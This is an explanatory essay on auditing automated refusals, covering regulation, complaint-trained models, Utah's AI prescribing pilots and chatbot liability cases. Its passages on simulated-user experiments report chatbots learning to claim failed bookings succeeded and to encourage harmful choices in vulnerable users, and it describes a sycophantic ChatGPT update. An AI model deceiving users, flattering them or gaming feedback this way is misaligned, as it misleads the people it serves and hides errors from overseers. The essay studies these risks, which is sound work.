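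CMS could instead reduce a company's total pay by the error rate in a random sample of its refusals. If 40% of the sample were wrong, the company would lose 40% of its pay, whether or not anyone appealed. An additional wrong refusal would then earn it nothing on average. Alternatively, CMS could pay a flat fee for every request, approved or refused. That would remove the direct reward for refusing, but it might encourage hurried reviews. A company hoping to renew its contract might also still want to show large savings.

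### European and US rules on automated decisions

Newer laws on data and AI apply to many kinds of deployer. They differ in whether they require anyone to look for errors:

| Rule | What the affected person gets | What someone must check |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Human review and a chance to contest certain fully automated decisions | No specific duty to measure errors |
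| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Notice and an explanation | The developer tests accuracy, and the deployer monitors the system |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | A way to opt out, or an appeal to a person | The business assesses risks, but need not calculate an error rate |
| California and Maryland laws on AI in health insurance | Protection against refusals made by software alone | The insurer periodically reviews the tool's performance and outcomes |
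| White House memorandum on federal agencies' AI (2025) | Human review and a chance to appeal | The agency tests high-impact AI before use and monitors it afterwards |

Article 22 restricts important decisions made solely by automated means. A company may still make them in some cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, but must then let her ask for human review and contest the result. Article 22 therefore relies mainly on the affected person to act. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's highest court held that automated credit scoring can itself count as a decision restricted by Article 22. Stewart notes that the court did not address whether people may test the system that scored them.

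The AI Act adds duties for deployers of high-risk systems, which include those used in decisions about credit and public benefits. Deployers will have to assign trained people to oversee these systems, monitor how they work and keep logs. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The right to an explanation covers the listed uses, so it will probably have little effect before the first date.

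Even then, the Act will not clearly require a deployer to re-examine a random sample of its own refusals. The developer's accuracy tests may reveal little about errors caused by a deployer's threshold or incomplete files. For private health insurance, the list covers pricing and assessing customers' risk but does not mention claims. A scheme like Robodebt might fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

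Stewart makes a different criticism of audits under the AI Act and a New York City law on hiring software. Stewart argues that findings about a whole population don't help one person challenge her own rejection. That is true, but such findings can help people who would never bring a challenge. The New York audits are weak for this purpose because they compare how often the software selects people from different groups, so a tool that wrongly rejects every group equally often would pass.

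Among these rules, the California and Maryland insurance laws come closest to requiring private companies to measure their errors. California insurers must periodically review the performance and outcomes of AI tools used to judge medical necessity, to make them as accurate as possible. Maryland requires a review at least every three months. But neither law explicitly requires reviews to include refusals that nobody appealed, so an insurer could review only appealed refusals and miss most of its errors.

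California's privacy rules, which cover decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment, rely more on appeals. A business generally has to let people opt out of an automated decision unless it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to change the result. This exception is reasonable for people who appeal, but it doesn't help those who don't.

The White House memorandum is the most complete of these rules as written, because it requires both testing and appeals. It applies to AI used on an agency's behalf, so it may cover the tools that WISeR's contractors use. But it does not bind private insurers acting for themselves, and agencies can waive its requirements in some cases.

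### A right to evidence

Stewart proposes giving people access to evidence before they have to sue. A person who received an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the model. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her case and see whether the result changed, without seeing the model's code. If a change that should be irrelevant, such as replacing "anxiety" with "anxiety symptoms", made a large difference, she would have grounds for an appeal and the company would have to justify the difference.

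In Stewart's example, an employer's model gives Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. That result gives her a much better reason to appeal than a letter explaining that her score was too low.

Stewart's legal cases offer some support for preferring evidence to explanations. People who had evidence succeeded about equally often whether the company had explained its decision well, badly or not at all. All four people who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost. But four is a very small sample, and people with strong claims may have found it easier to obtain evidence.

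These tests would reveal inconsistency better than consistent error. If the invented insurer's model wrongly refused every request for a certain scan, rewording the request would not change the result. The patient would need to compare the model's rule with her policy. She would also have to run the tests within 30 days, which is a lot to expect of someone too ill to file an appeal. Regulators could run them without waiting for her. Stewart suggests that agencies test models unannounced, to catch companies whose models behave differently when someone is checking.

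## How AI systems trained on complaints learn where errors go unnoticed

A deployer that judges its model by the complaints it receives can end up with a model whose errors mostly harm people who rarely complain, even if nobody intended that result.

Suppose a company adjusts its model to reduce complaints. Let *x* be what the model has on file about a person, *e*(*x*) the chance that it decides her case wrongly, and *c*(*x*) the chance that she contests a wrong decision. The company wants a low average for *e*(*x*), but it actually minimises the average of:

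*e*(*x*) · *c*(*x*)

An error that nobody contests adds nothing to this average, so the company counts it as a correct decision. Using successful appeals instead of complaints has the same flaw.

### Fewer complaints and more errors

Suppose the company decides 1,000 cases from each of two groups. People in the vocal group contest 30% of wrong decisions, and people in the quiet group contest 5%. The company is choosing between two versions of its model, policy A and policy B:

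| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, vocal group | 10% | 2% |
| Error rate, quiet group | 10% | 30% |
| All errors | 100 + 100 = 200 | 20 + 300 = 320 |
| Contested errors | 30 + 5 = 35 | 6 + 15 = 21 |
| Visible error rate | 1.75% | 1.05% |
| True error rate | 10% | 16% |

The company chooses policy B and believes that it has cut errors by 40%, when they have risen by 60%. Policy B adds two and a half errors in the quiet group for each one it removes from the vocal group. Because an error in the vocal group produces six times as many complaints on average as an error in the quiet group, the company will prefer any change that adds fewer than six errors to the quiet group for each one it removes from the vocal group.

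The model can learn who is likely to contest an error without being given each person's group, as long as something in their file, such as a previous appeal, correlates with contesting.

Complaints are a better guide when there is no such trade-off. Fixing a fault that affects everyone reduces both complaints and errors. But if, for example, staff can double-check only some cases, a system tuned on complaints will send them the cases of people likely to object.

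Complaints also fall if people become less likely to contest. Halving both contest rates would cut policy A's visible error rate to 0.875%, lower than policy B's, without correcting any decisions. If the model also writes the refusal letters, training it on complaints could favour letters that discourage appeals.

### The selective labels problem

To train a model to avoid errors, a company needs past decisions labeled as right or wrong, but complaints supply labels for only some of them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as past decisions hiding the true outcome of some cases. Bail is a common example, because the court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases her.

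Judges probably also rely on information that the data leave out, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out. The defendants they release may therefore differ from those they detain, even if their files look the same. Complaints have a similar problem, since one patient may appeal because her doctor offered to help, while another with an identical file is too ill to try.

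### Weighting complaints

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, studied data in which only some positive cases are labeled and the status of every other case is unknown. In medical records, for example, a patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. Similarly, a decision that nobody contested may be correct, or it may be an error that nobody reported.

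Their repair weights each known case by one divided by its chance of getting a label. For complaints, the weight is 1/*c*(*x*), so a contested error from the vocal group counts as 3.3 errors and one from the quiet group counts as 20. Under policy B, the 6 and 15 contested errors become 20 and 300, which are the true numbers. Under policy A, the weighted counts are 100 and 100. The company would now choose policy A because its total is lower.

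Bekker and colleagues prove that their weighted estimate is correct on average if the chances are known. A company seldom knows how likely each person is to contest an error, and it can't work this out from complaints alone. If the company assumed that everyone was equally likely to contest, all the weights would be the same and it would still choose policy B.

Weighting also becomes unreliable when almost nobody contests. Suppose people contest 0.2% of errors, so the company counts each contested error as 500. If the model makes 100 errors a year, there is about an 82% chance that nobody will contest any, and the company will estimate that it made none. If one person contests, the company will estimate 500. If nobody in a group ever contests, the company has no contested errors from that group to weight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026)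 therefore assumes "strict overlap" for its exact estimates, which means every kind of case must have some minimum chance of getting a label.

Comparing groups requires less information than counting every error. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) test whether a group files more than its share of reports. If no group's ratio of reports to harmful incidents is more than 25% above the average, a group that files 1.75 times its share of reports must suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the population as a whole. In real data on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, their method identified groups already known to suffer more harm.

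In the example, the switch to policy B raises the quiet group's complaints from 5 to 15, even though total complaints fall. A company that tracked the groups separately would see a warning. But it would have to know which groups to track, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reporting rates are hard to estimate. A group could also be subject to many errors and still file few reports.

A random audit supplies the missing labels, and the company knows how to weight them because it sets each case's chance of selection. If experts re-examined 100 random cases from each group, they would expect to find 10 errors in each under policy A, and 2 and 30 under policy B. At $300 each, the 200 reviews needed to check one policy would cost $60,000.

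Complaints are still useful for finding out what went wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found that language models revising their answers fixed the problem much more often when they had users' feedback. Other language models acting as judges often failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred a worse one. A company that replaced both complaints and expert auditors with an automated judge could therefore miss errors that its customers had noticed.

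### Experiments with simulated users

Research on chatbots provides the clearest evidence that training can lead a model to treat people differently according to the feedback they give. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on positive and negative ratings of their answers from other language models playing the users.

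In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. The false claim closely resembles an uncontested error, because a customer who believes she has a ticket has no reason to complain.

In another setting, users told the chatbot about temptations such as drug use. A vulnerable minority, whose background notes implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave it better ratings when it encouraged them to give in. Even when these people were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the notes did not describe them as gullible. Because these users approved of the bad advice, this setting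 does not directly test what happens when people stay silent.

The harm was hard to detect and prevent. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. That often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and began talking users out of buying one.

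In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) extended these experiments to 11 models, with half of the users vulnerable. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when users discussed ongoing problems with a therapy chatbot, but more when users asked a general chatbot about politics or about trying something harmful for the first time. Telling the general chatbot to act as a therapist removed the link between model size and exploitation when users asked about trying something harmful.

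Three of the models treated both kinds of user alike before training but diverged widely by the end, so a deployer can't rely on a test done before training. The experiments used simulated feedback, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to feedback from real people.

### Evidence from deployed systems

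Companies have run into some related problems when training deployed chatbots on users' feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in 1,000. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, although most users who liked an answer probably didn't react.

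In a live test, the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The signal sometimes penalised justified refusals too, since people rarely reward them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more serious failure, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably contributed to the problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

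Predictions of what users will like can also be wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of eight new versions of Meta's social chatbots increased engagement. For one version, a model trained on user traffic predicted a clear improvement, but engagement fell. Meta relied mainly on preferences from trained annotators, partly because signals from users were noisy.

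These cases show that a system can get better feedback while getting worse in other ways, but not that any system made more errors for the users who complained least. Researchers have demonstrated that kind of targeting only in simulation, and apparently no one has published a demonstration in a deployed system that decides claims, loans or benefits. Detecting it would require auditing uncontested decisions, which few deployers do.

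Evidence from one real system is somewhat reassuring about unequal appeals. *Fairness Drift* (2026) studied Cook County's property tax assessments after a reformed algorithm made them fairer between cheap and expensive homes. Appeals still varied with socioeconomic status, but they barely reduced the gain in fairness. The study doesn't test what would happen if the county trained its algorithm on those appeals.

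According to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*, a Senate report found that by December 2022 UnitedHealthcare had a working group exploring how machine learning could predict which cases involving care after a hospital stay were most likely to be appealed and overturned. An insurer could use such predictions to correct mistakes before patients have to appeal. But if it corrected only those cases, it would leave the remaining errors with patients who were unlikely to object, much as policy B does.

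Training on feedback after release is also becoming more practical. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained models on users' follow-up messages and improved their results on standard tests without harming other abilities. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents learned from a single yes-or-no verdict after each task, which the study compares to a customer confirming that her problem is solved. The verdicts in the study were always correct, but a real customer might mistakenly confirm a booking that does not exist.

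### After the warning

Suppose a researcher warns the hypothetical insurer that tuning its model on successful appeals may be shifting errors onto patients who don't appeal. The warning gives the insurer notice of a risk, just as losing a run of appeals would, so it should at least check a sample of the decisions that patients didn't appeal.

Policy B's advantage follows from arithmetic and does not depend on how chatbots behave. The insurer could point out, however, that researchers have shown the effect only in simulated chatbots. It is uncertain whether this insurer's model has learned a similar trade-off, so the insurer should check, but it has good reason not to switch the model off immediately.

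The insurer is responsible for choosing to measure success by appeals, even if it never intended to favour vocal patients. Similarly, a manager who pays clerks a bonus for receiving few complaints may not foresee that they will neglect quiet customers, but she is responsible for the bonus and should change it when she learns of the neglect. If a vendor trained the model, the insurer still decided which results to send back and whether to install the update. OpenAI accepted a similar responsibility after its failed update, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

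US insurance regulators already object when insurers do this deliberately in pricing. A white paper from their national association considers it unfairly discriminatory to set prices according to a customer's "Propensity to Ask Questions or File Complaints". Consumer Reports (2020) counts about 18 states, plus Washington DC, that had acted against the wider practice of adjusting prices to what customers will tolerate. The white paper concerns prices, not claims, but a patient who is unlikely to complain has at least as strong an objection to losing a benefit she is owed as to paying a higher premium.

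After the warning, the insurer should stop installing updates just because appeals fall. It should compare random samples of decisions from the old and new versions. If the new version makes more errors, the insurer should go back to the old one and correct the errors the new one has already made. Under policy B in the example, the insurer would have to find 299 errors that nobody contested.

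## Norms for deploying AI agents with known error rates

Many of the models insurers use only recommend a refusal, which a person then signs. An AI agent can itself refuse a refund, renew a prescription or close an account without anyone reading the case first.

Suppose an online shop's agent refuses 20,000 refund requests in a year, averaging $60 each. The shop's own return policy entitled 2,400 of those customers, or 12%, to a refund. Only 72 of them contest the refusal, and all 72 get their refunds. The shop keeps the $139,680 it owes the other 2,328.

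An agent can repeat one mistake very quickly, whereas a clerk who misreads the return policy affects only the customers she serves. If a shop allows returns within 30 days of delivery but its agent counts from the order date, the agent can keep refusing valid returns from customers whose parcels were slow until somebody notices the error. But the agent also leaves a record of each decision, so the shop can find those customers with much less work than an insurer needs to re-examine medical files.

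Some of an agent's actions are harder to undo than a refusal. An agent that mistakes a customer for a fraudster might close her account and cancel her other orders, including a birthday present. If she gets a $60 refund next month, the present will still have missed the birthday. She may not realise that software made the decision, or that there was a decision, if she sees only a message that the item "isn't eligible".

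Responsibility is also more spread out. One company trains the model, a second may build the refund agent with it, the shop writes the return policy, and a customer or an employee types the request. The developer can test how well the model follows written policies in general. But only the shop has both the return policy and the order records, so it is best placed to measure how often its agent wrongly refuses refunds. That is a good reason to make the shop do so, even if it can later recover some of the cost from a vendor that sold it a faulty agent.

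### Error rates by task

Utah has some of the most relevant public data on a deployed agent. A state office there can temporarily relax a rule so that a company can test AI under supervision. One company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Clinicians who checked its recommendations agreed with most of them.

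Neither percentage is an error rate, since passing on a difficult case may be what the agent should do. The evidence is also limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians did the checking, though the state has begun an independent review.

An agent may be reliable on one task and poor on a closely related one. Doctronic's AI could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medicines now needs its own 250. Under the old rule, 240 easy renewals could have helped qualify the agent for a drug it had hardly handled. The shop has the same problem if it reports a single error rate for refusals of headphones, furniture and plane tickets.

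### Review that no patient has to request

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. The AI may choose only from certain creams and other treatments applied to the skin. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of review:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
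|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. It must report any severe event within 24 hours, and physicians then resume reviewing every prescription.

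Most of this review happens whether or not a patient complains, which matters because a patient given an unsuitable cream may never suspect a mistake. The review could still miss many errors. If physicians would disagree with 8% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, there is an 18% chance that they would disagree with five or fewer of the first 100, which would meet the agreement target. In the third stage, if the AI writes 500 prescriptions in a month and 2% are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no errors. Physicians also make mistakes, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a prescription is right.

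Doctors' organisations have objected to Utah's approach, mainly over Doctronic. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and the American College of Physicians urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians review every renewal in the first phase, but this answers the objection only for that phase. After that, a physician might find a wrong prescription only once the patient has used the drug, which may be tolerable for an acne cream but not for a heart drug. Utah has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list.

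Nolla charges patients from $4.99 a month for treatment, so it probably gains more from an unnecessary prescription than from turning a patient away. Reviewing prescriptions therefore catches the errors it has most reason to tolerate. The shop gains when it refuses refunds, so it should review a sample of those refusals, because auditing the refunds it paid would mostly protect the shop itself.

### An audit and a limit for the refund agent

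If checking a refusal costs $8, the shop can audit a random sample of 400 for $3,200. Suppose the reviewers find that 48 of them, or 12%, were wrong, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The audit costs little compared with the $139,680 the shop is keeping. An audit is much less reasonable for a tiny shop with 200 refusals a year, which would spend $1,600 checking all of them to find $1,440 in errors. A vendor that supplies the same agent to hundreds of small shops could run one audit across all of them, although it would miss mistakes specific to one shop's policy.

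The shop then needs a limit to compare the result with. One percentage for every refusal would treat a phone case and a laptop alike. Let *H* be the harm a wrong refusal does to the customer and *L* the average harm per refusal that the shop will accept. The highest acceptable error rate is:

*L* / *H*

With *L* at $3, the agent may wrongly refuse 7.5% of requests where an error costs the customer $40. If an error costs $600, counting the refund and the overdraft fees that follow, the limit is 0.5%. If 12% of the agent's refusals in each group are wrong, it fails both limits. A sample of 400 would be too small to confirm that an agent met the 0.5% limit. If 1,000 refusals a year are that serious, having a person check each one before the customer hears about it would cost $8,000.

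Utah's thresholds follow a similar pattern. Doctronic's prescription renewals, which include psychiatric drugs, require more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla's acne treatments require 95% agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

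The shop's $3 limit is arbitrary, and the shop, which profits from the errors, chose it. A regulator could set the figure, or the shop could publish it so that customers can compare shops. Comparing the agent with the staff it replaced also helps, though the staff would be a poor standard if they were careless. Whatever the figure, the limit should determine only how the shop may use the agent, not whether the shop repays customers it wrongly refused.

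### Notice, a button and similar cases

A refusal notice should state that software made the decision, which rule it applied and what facts it relied on. A customer whose parcel took two weeks to arrive can see the mistake at once if the notice states that she sent the item back 34 days after ordering it. Utah already requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI in consumer transactions, but disclosure alone doesn't give a customer a reason to think the decision was wrong.

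The message should also contain a button that sends the case to a person. If half of all refused customers press it, the shop would pay $80,000 for 10,000 reviews, find 1,200 of its 2,400 errors and refund $72,000. The shop can fairly object that most of the review money would go on confirming correct refusals, and that people who know they have no claim would press a free button. Giving a specific reason for the refusal should discourage some of them, because customers who can see that the refusal was right have little to gain from a review. The shop could also limit each order to one free review.

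One successful contest can correct many errors if the shop finds out why the agent was wrong. Suppose a customer wins because the agent counted her 30 days from the wrong date. The shop searches its records, which might take an employee a day, and finds 900 other refusals with the same fault. It pays those customers a total of $54,000 without any of them having to contest their refusals.

This rule could discourage the shop from refunding customers just to keep them happy, since each such refund would oblige it to pay hundreds of others. So the shop should record why it reversed each refusal and search for similar cases only when the agent misapplied a rule or misread a type of evidence. It could avoid these searches by recording every reversal as goodwill, which is one more reason for an auditor to check the reversals too.

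### When to take decisions away from the agent

If the agent exceeds its limit, the shop could let it keep approving refunds and have staff check every refusal before it takes effect, instead of switching it off. Checking 5,000 refusals in a quarter would cost $40,000, and honest customers would wait a little longer.

Under a strict limit, a good agent will sometimes fail an audit by chance. If the true error rate is 6%, a sample of 400 has about a 9% chance of coming out above 7.5%. With four audits a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly a third. After a first bad result, the shop could immediately draw a second sample, hold back refusals in the meantime, and restrict the agent only if the second result is also too high. An agent with a 6% error rate would fail both samples less than 1% of the time.

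Halting the agent could also make customers worse off. If staff wrongly refuse 15% of requests and the agent wrongly refuses 12%, sending every request back to staff would add errors. In that case, the shop should keep the agent and add checks where it fails most often. But the shop can only justify this if it has measured the staff's error rate.

A deployer should never lift a restriction on an agent because complaints have fallen. Suppose a shop adds the sentence "This decision is final" to its agent's refusals, and contested refusals drop from 72 a year to 20 even though the agent hasn't improved. If the shop trains the agent on complaints, the agent may learn to make its errors where people object least. Ignoring a fall in complaints means the shop has to pay for audits. It also means ignoring some real evidence, since complaints do fall when an agent improves. The shop can still treat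 a rise in complaints as a warning.

### Who answers for what an agent tells people

An agent can also harm customers by misinforming them. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days, but linked to a web page stating that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the discount.

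In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal described the airline as suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this defence, finding that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

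In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a German appeals court, reached a similar result. A beauty clinic's chatbot had falsely told a user that the clinic's two well-known doctors were specialists in plastic surgery. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its training material did not contain the false claim. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for its answers. The court noted that the clinic had easily stopped the chatbot from making the claim after the complaint. It allowed a further appeal. Later that month a Munich court held a search engine operator directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI-written summaries, treating them as the operator's own content (LG München I (2026)).

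A Chinese court decided differently in January. A man named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged it, it promised to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. Sixth Tone reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim because an AI can't make a binding promise on its own and the developer hadn't authorised it to make one. Gowling WLG adds that Chinese courts ask whether the developer was at fault, and that neither side appealed. Differences in the facts help reconcile this ruling with the Air Canada one. The AI Liang used was answering a question about a university its developer didn't run, while Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to a customer about to buy a ticket.

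DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers, however careful the companies were. *Moffatt* didn't impose strict liability, because the tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care. The airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company that could produce regular audits might have a stronger defence.

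As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision. California, however, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and argue that someone else was partly at fault, so the shop and its vendor could share the blame.

*Moffatt* should help a customer whom the refund agent wrongly tells that her return is late, because she relies on that statement when she gives up, which costs her $60. But most such customers would never find out that the agent was wrong. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a chatbot that offered 80% off to a customer, who then placed an order for more than £8,000. An ordinary refusal attracts less attention than an offer like that because it looks plausible even when it is wrong. The claimant in *Moffatt* also had a screenshot and pursued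 the claim for more than a year, which few people would do for C$650.

In February 2023 an Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. An update would help future passengers, but to help earlier ones the airline would also have had to search its chat records for people who got the same answer and then paid full fare. The decision mentions no such search. The Hamm case did a little more to protect people who don't complain, because the consumer organisation could sue without finding a patient who had lost money. The resulting order protects future users of that chatbot but doesn't compensate past ones.

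### What developers allow

Model developers also restrict what a deployer may tell an agent to do. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets a business limit what the model helps customers with, but not use the model as a tool against them. By default, whatever the business instructs, the model should tell customers what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. It should also refuse to help break consumer protection law at their expense. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, such as insurance and credit, without human review.

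Under rules like Anthropic's, the shop could tell its agent to refuse returns of opened headphones, which is an ordinary business restriction. It couldn't tell the agent to convince customers they have no right to a refund when the agent has evidence that they do. An instruction never to mention the review button is harder to classify. Shops don't have to advertise every service, but this silence keeps the customer from recovering money she may be owed.

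These rules mainly concern instructions and individual conversations, but an agent can have a high error rate without any hostile instruction. The shop's agent tries to apply the policy and gets it wrong 12% of the time. It can't detect that rate from one conversation, and the shop decides outside the conversation to leave the errors uncorrected. Human review might catch some of them, but a $60 refund would hardly count as a high-stakes decision. The agent might also process a queue of requests without talking to customers, in which case rules about how it treats its users would protect those customers less clearly.

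A developer could close part of this gap by requiring businesses that use its models for refusals to audit a random sample of those refusals. The developer would then have to check that thousands of customers comply, and it earns money from each of them. It could start with the largest deployers, where one audit covers the most people.

### When AI writes the appeal

AI can also make decisions easier to contest. Several services now draft health insurance appeals from a refusal letter and the patient's records, and a general chatbot can write a complaint to a shop in seconds. There seems to be no good study of whether such tools raise contest rates. Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appealed more often in 2024 than in 2019, but the tools weren't common for much of that period, and the figures don't show who wrote the appeals.

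Tools that make appealing easier should, in theory, help people who are deterred by the work involved. If a tool cuts the burden of appealing over a $1,000 claim from $300 to $30, a patient needs only a 3% chance of winning, instead of 30%, to make an appeal worthwhile. The tool does nothing for a patient who doesn't know she can appeal or is too ill to open the denial letter.

Suppose such tools raise the shop's contest rate from 3% to 60%, for right and wrong refusals alike, and each contest costs $8 to review. If staff still reverse every wrong refusal that a customer contests, the shop's average saving on a wrong refusal falls from about $58 to about $19, or $46,080 a year across all 2,400 wrong refusals. But the shop would also spend $84,480 reviewing 10,560 contests of correct refusals, so refusing people carelessly would now lose it money.

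The shop could respond by making better first decisions or by having a second agent answer the appeals at almost no cost. If that agent rejected half of the valid appeals, the shop would save about $42 on each wrong refusal, or $100,800 a year, and customers' tools would probably start sending second appeals. The shop would also learn less from each appeal, because a customer's effort in contesting a decision is weak evidence that she has a case, while a letter that anyone can generate for free is almost no evidence. If some tools invent facts, reviewers may also begin to distrust honest letters.

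Which response is more profitable depends largely on who decides the appeals. The second agent is profitable only because it can reject valid claims without consequence. An auditor who sampled rejected appeals as well as uncontested refusals would find those errors. If the shop then had to pay the customers it had wrongly refused twice, it would gain little from automating the rejections.
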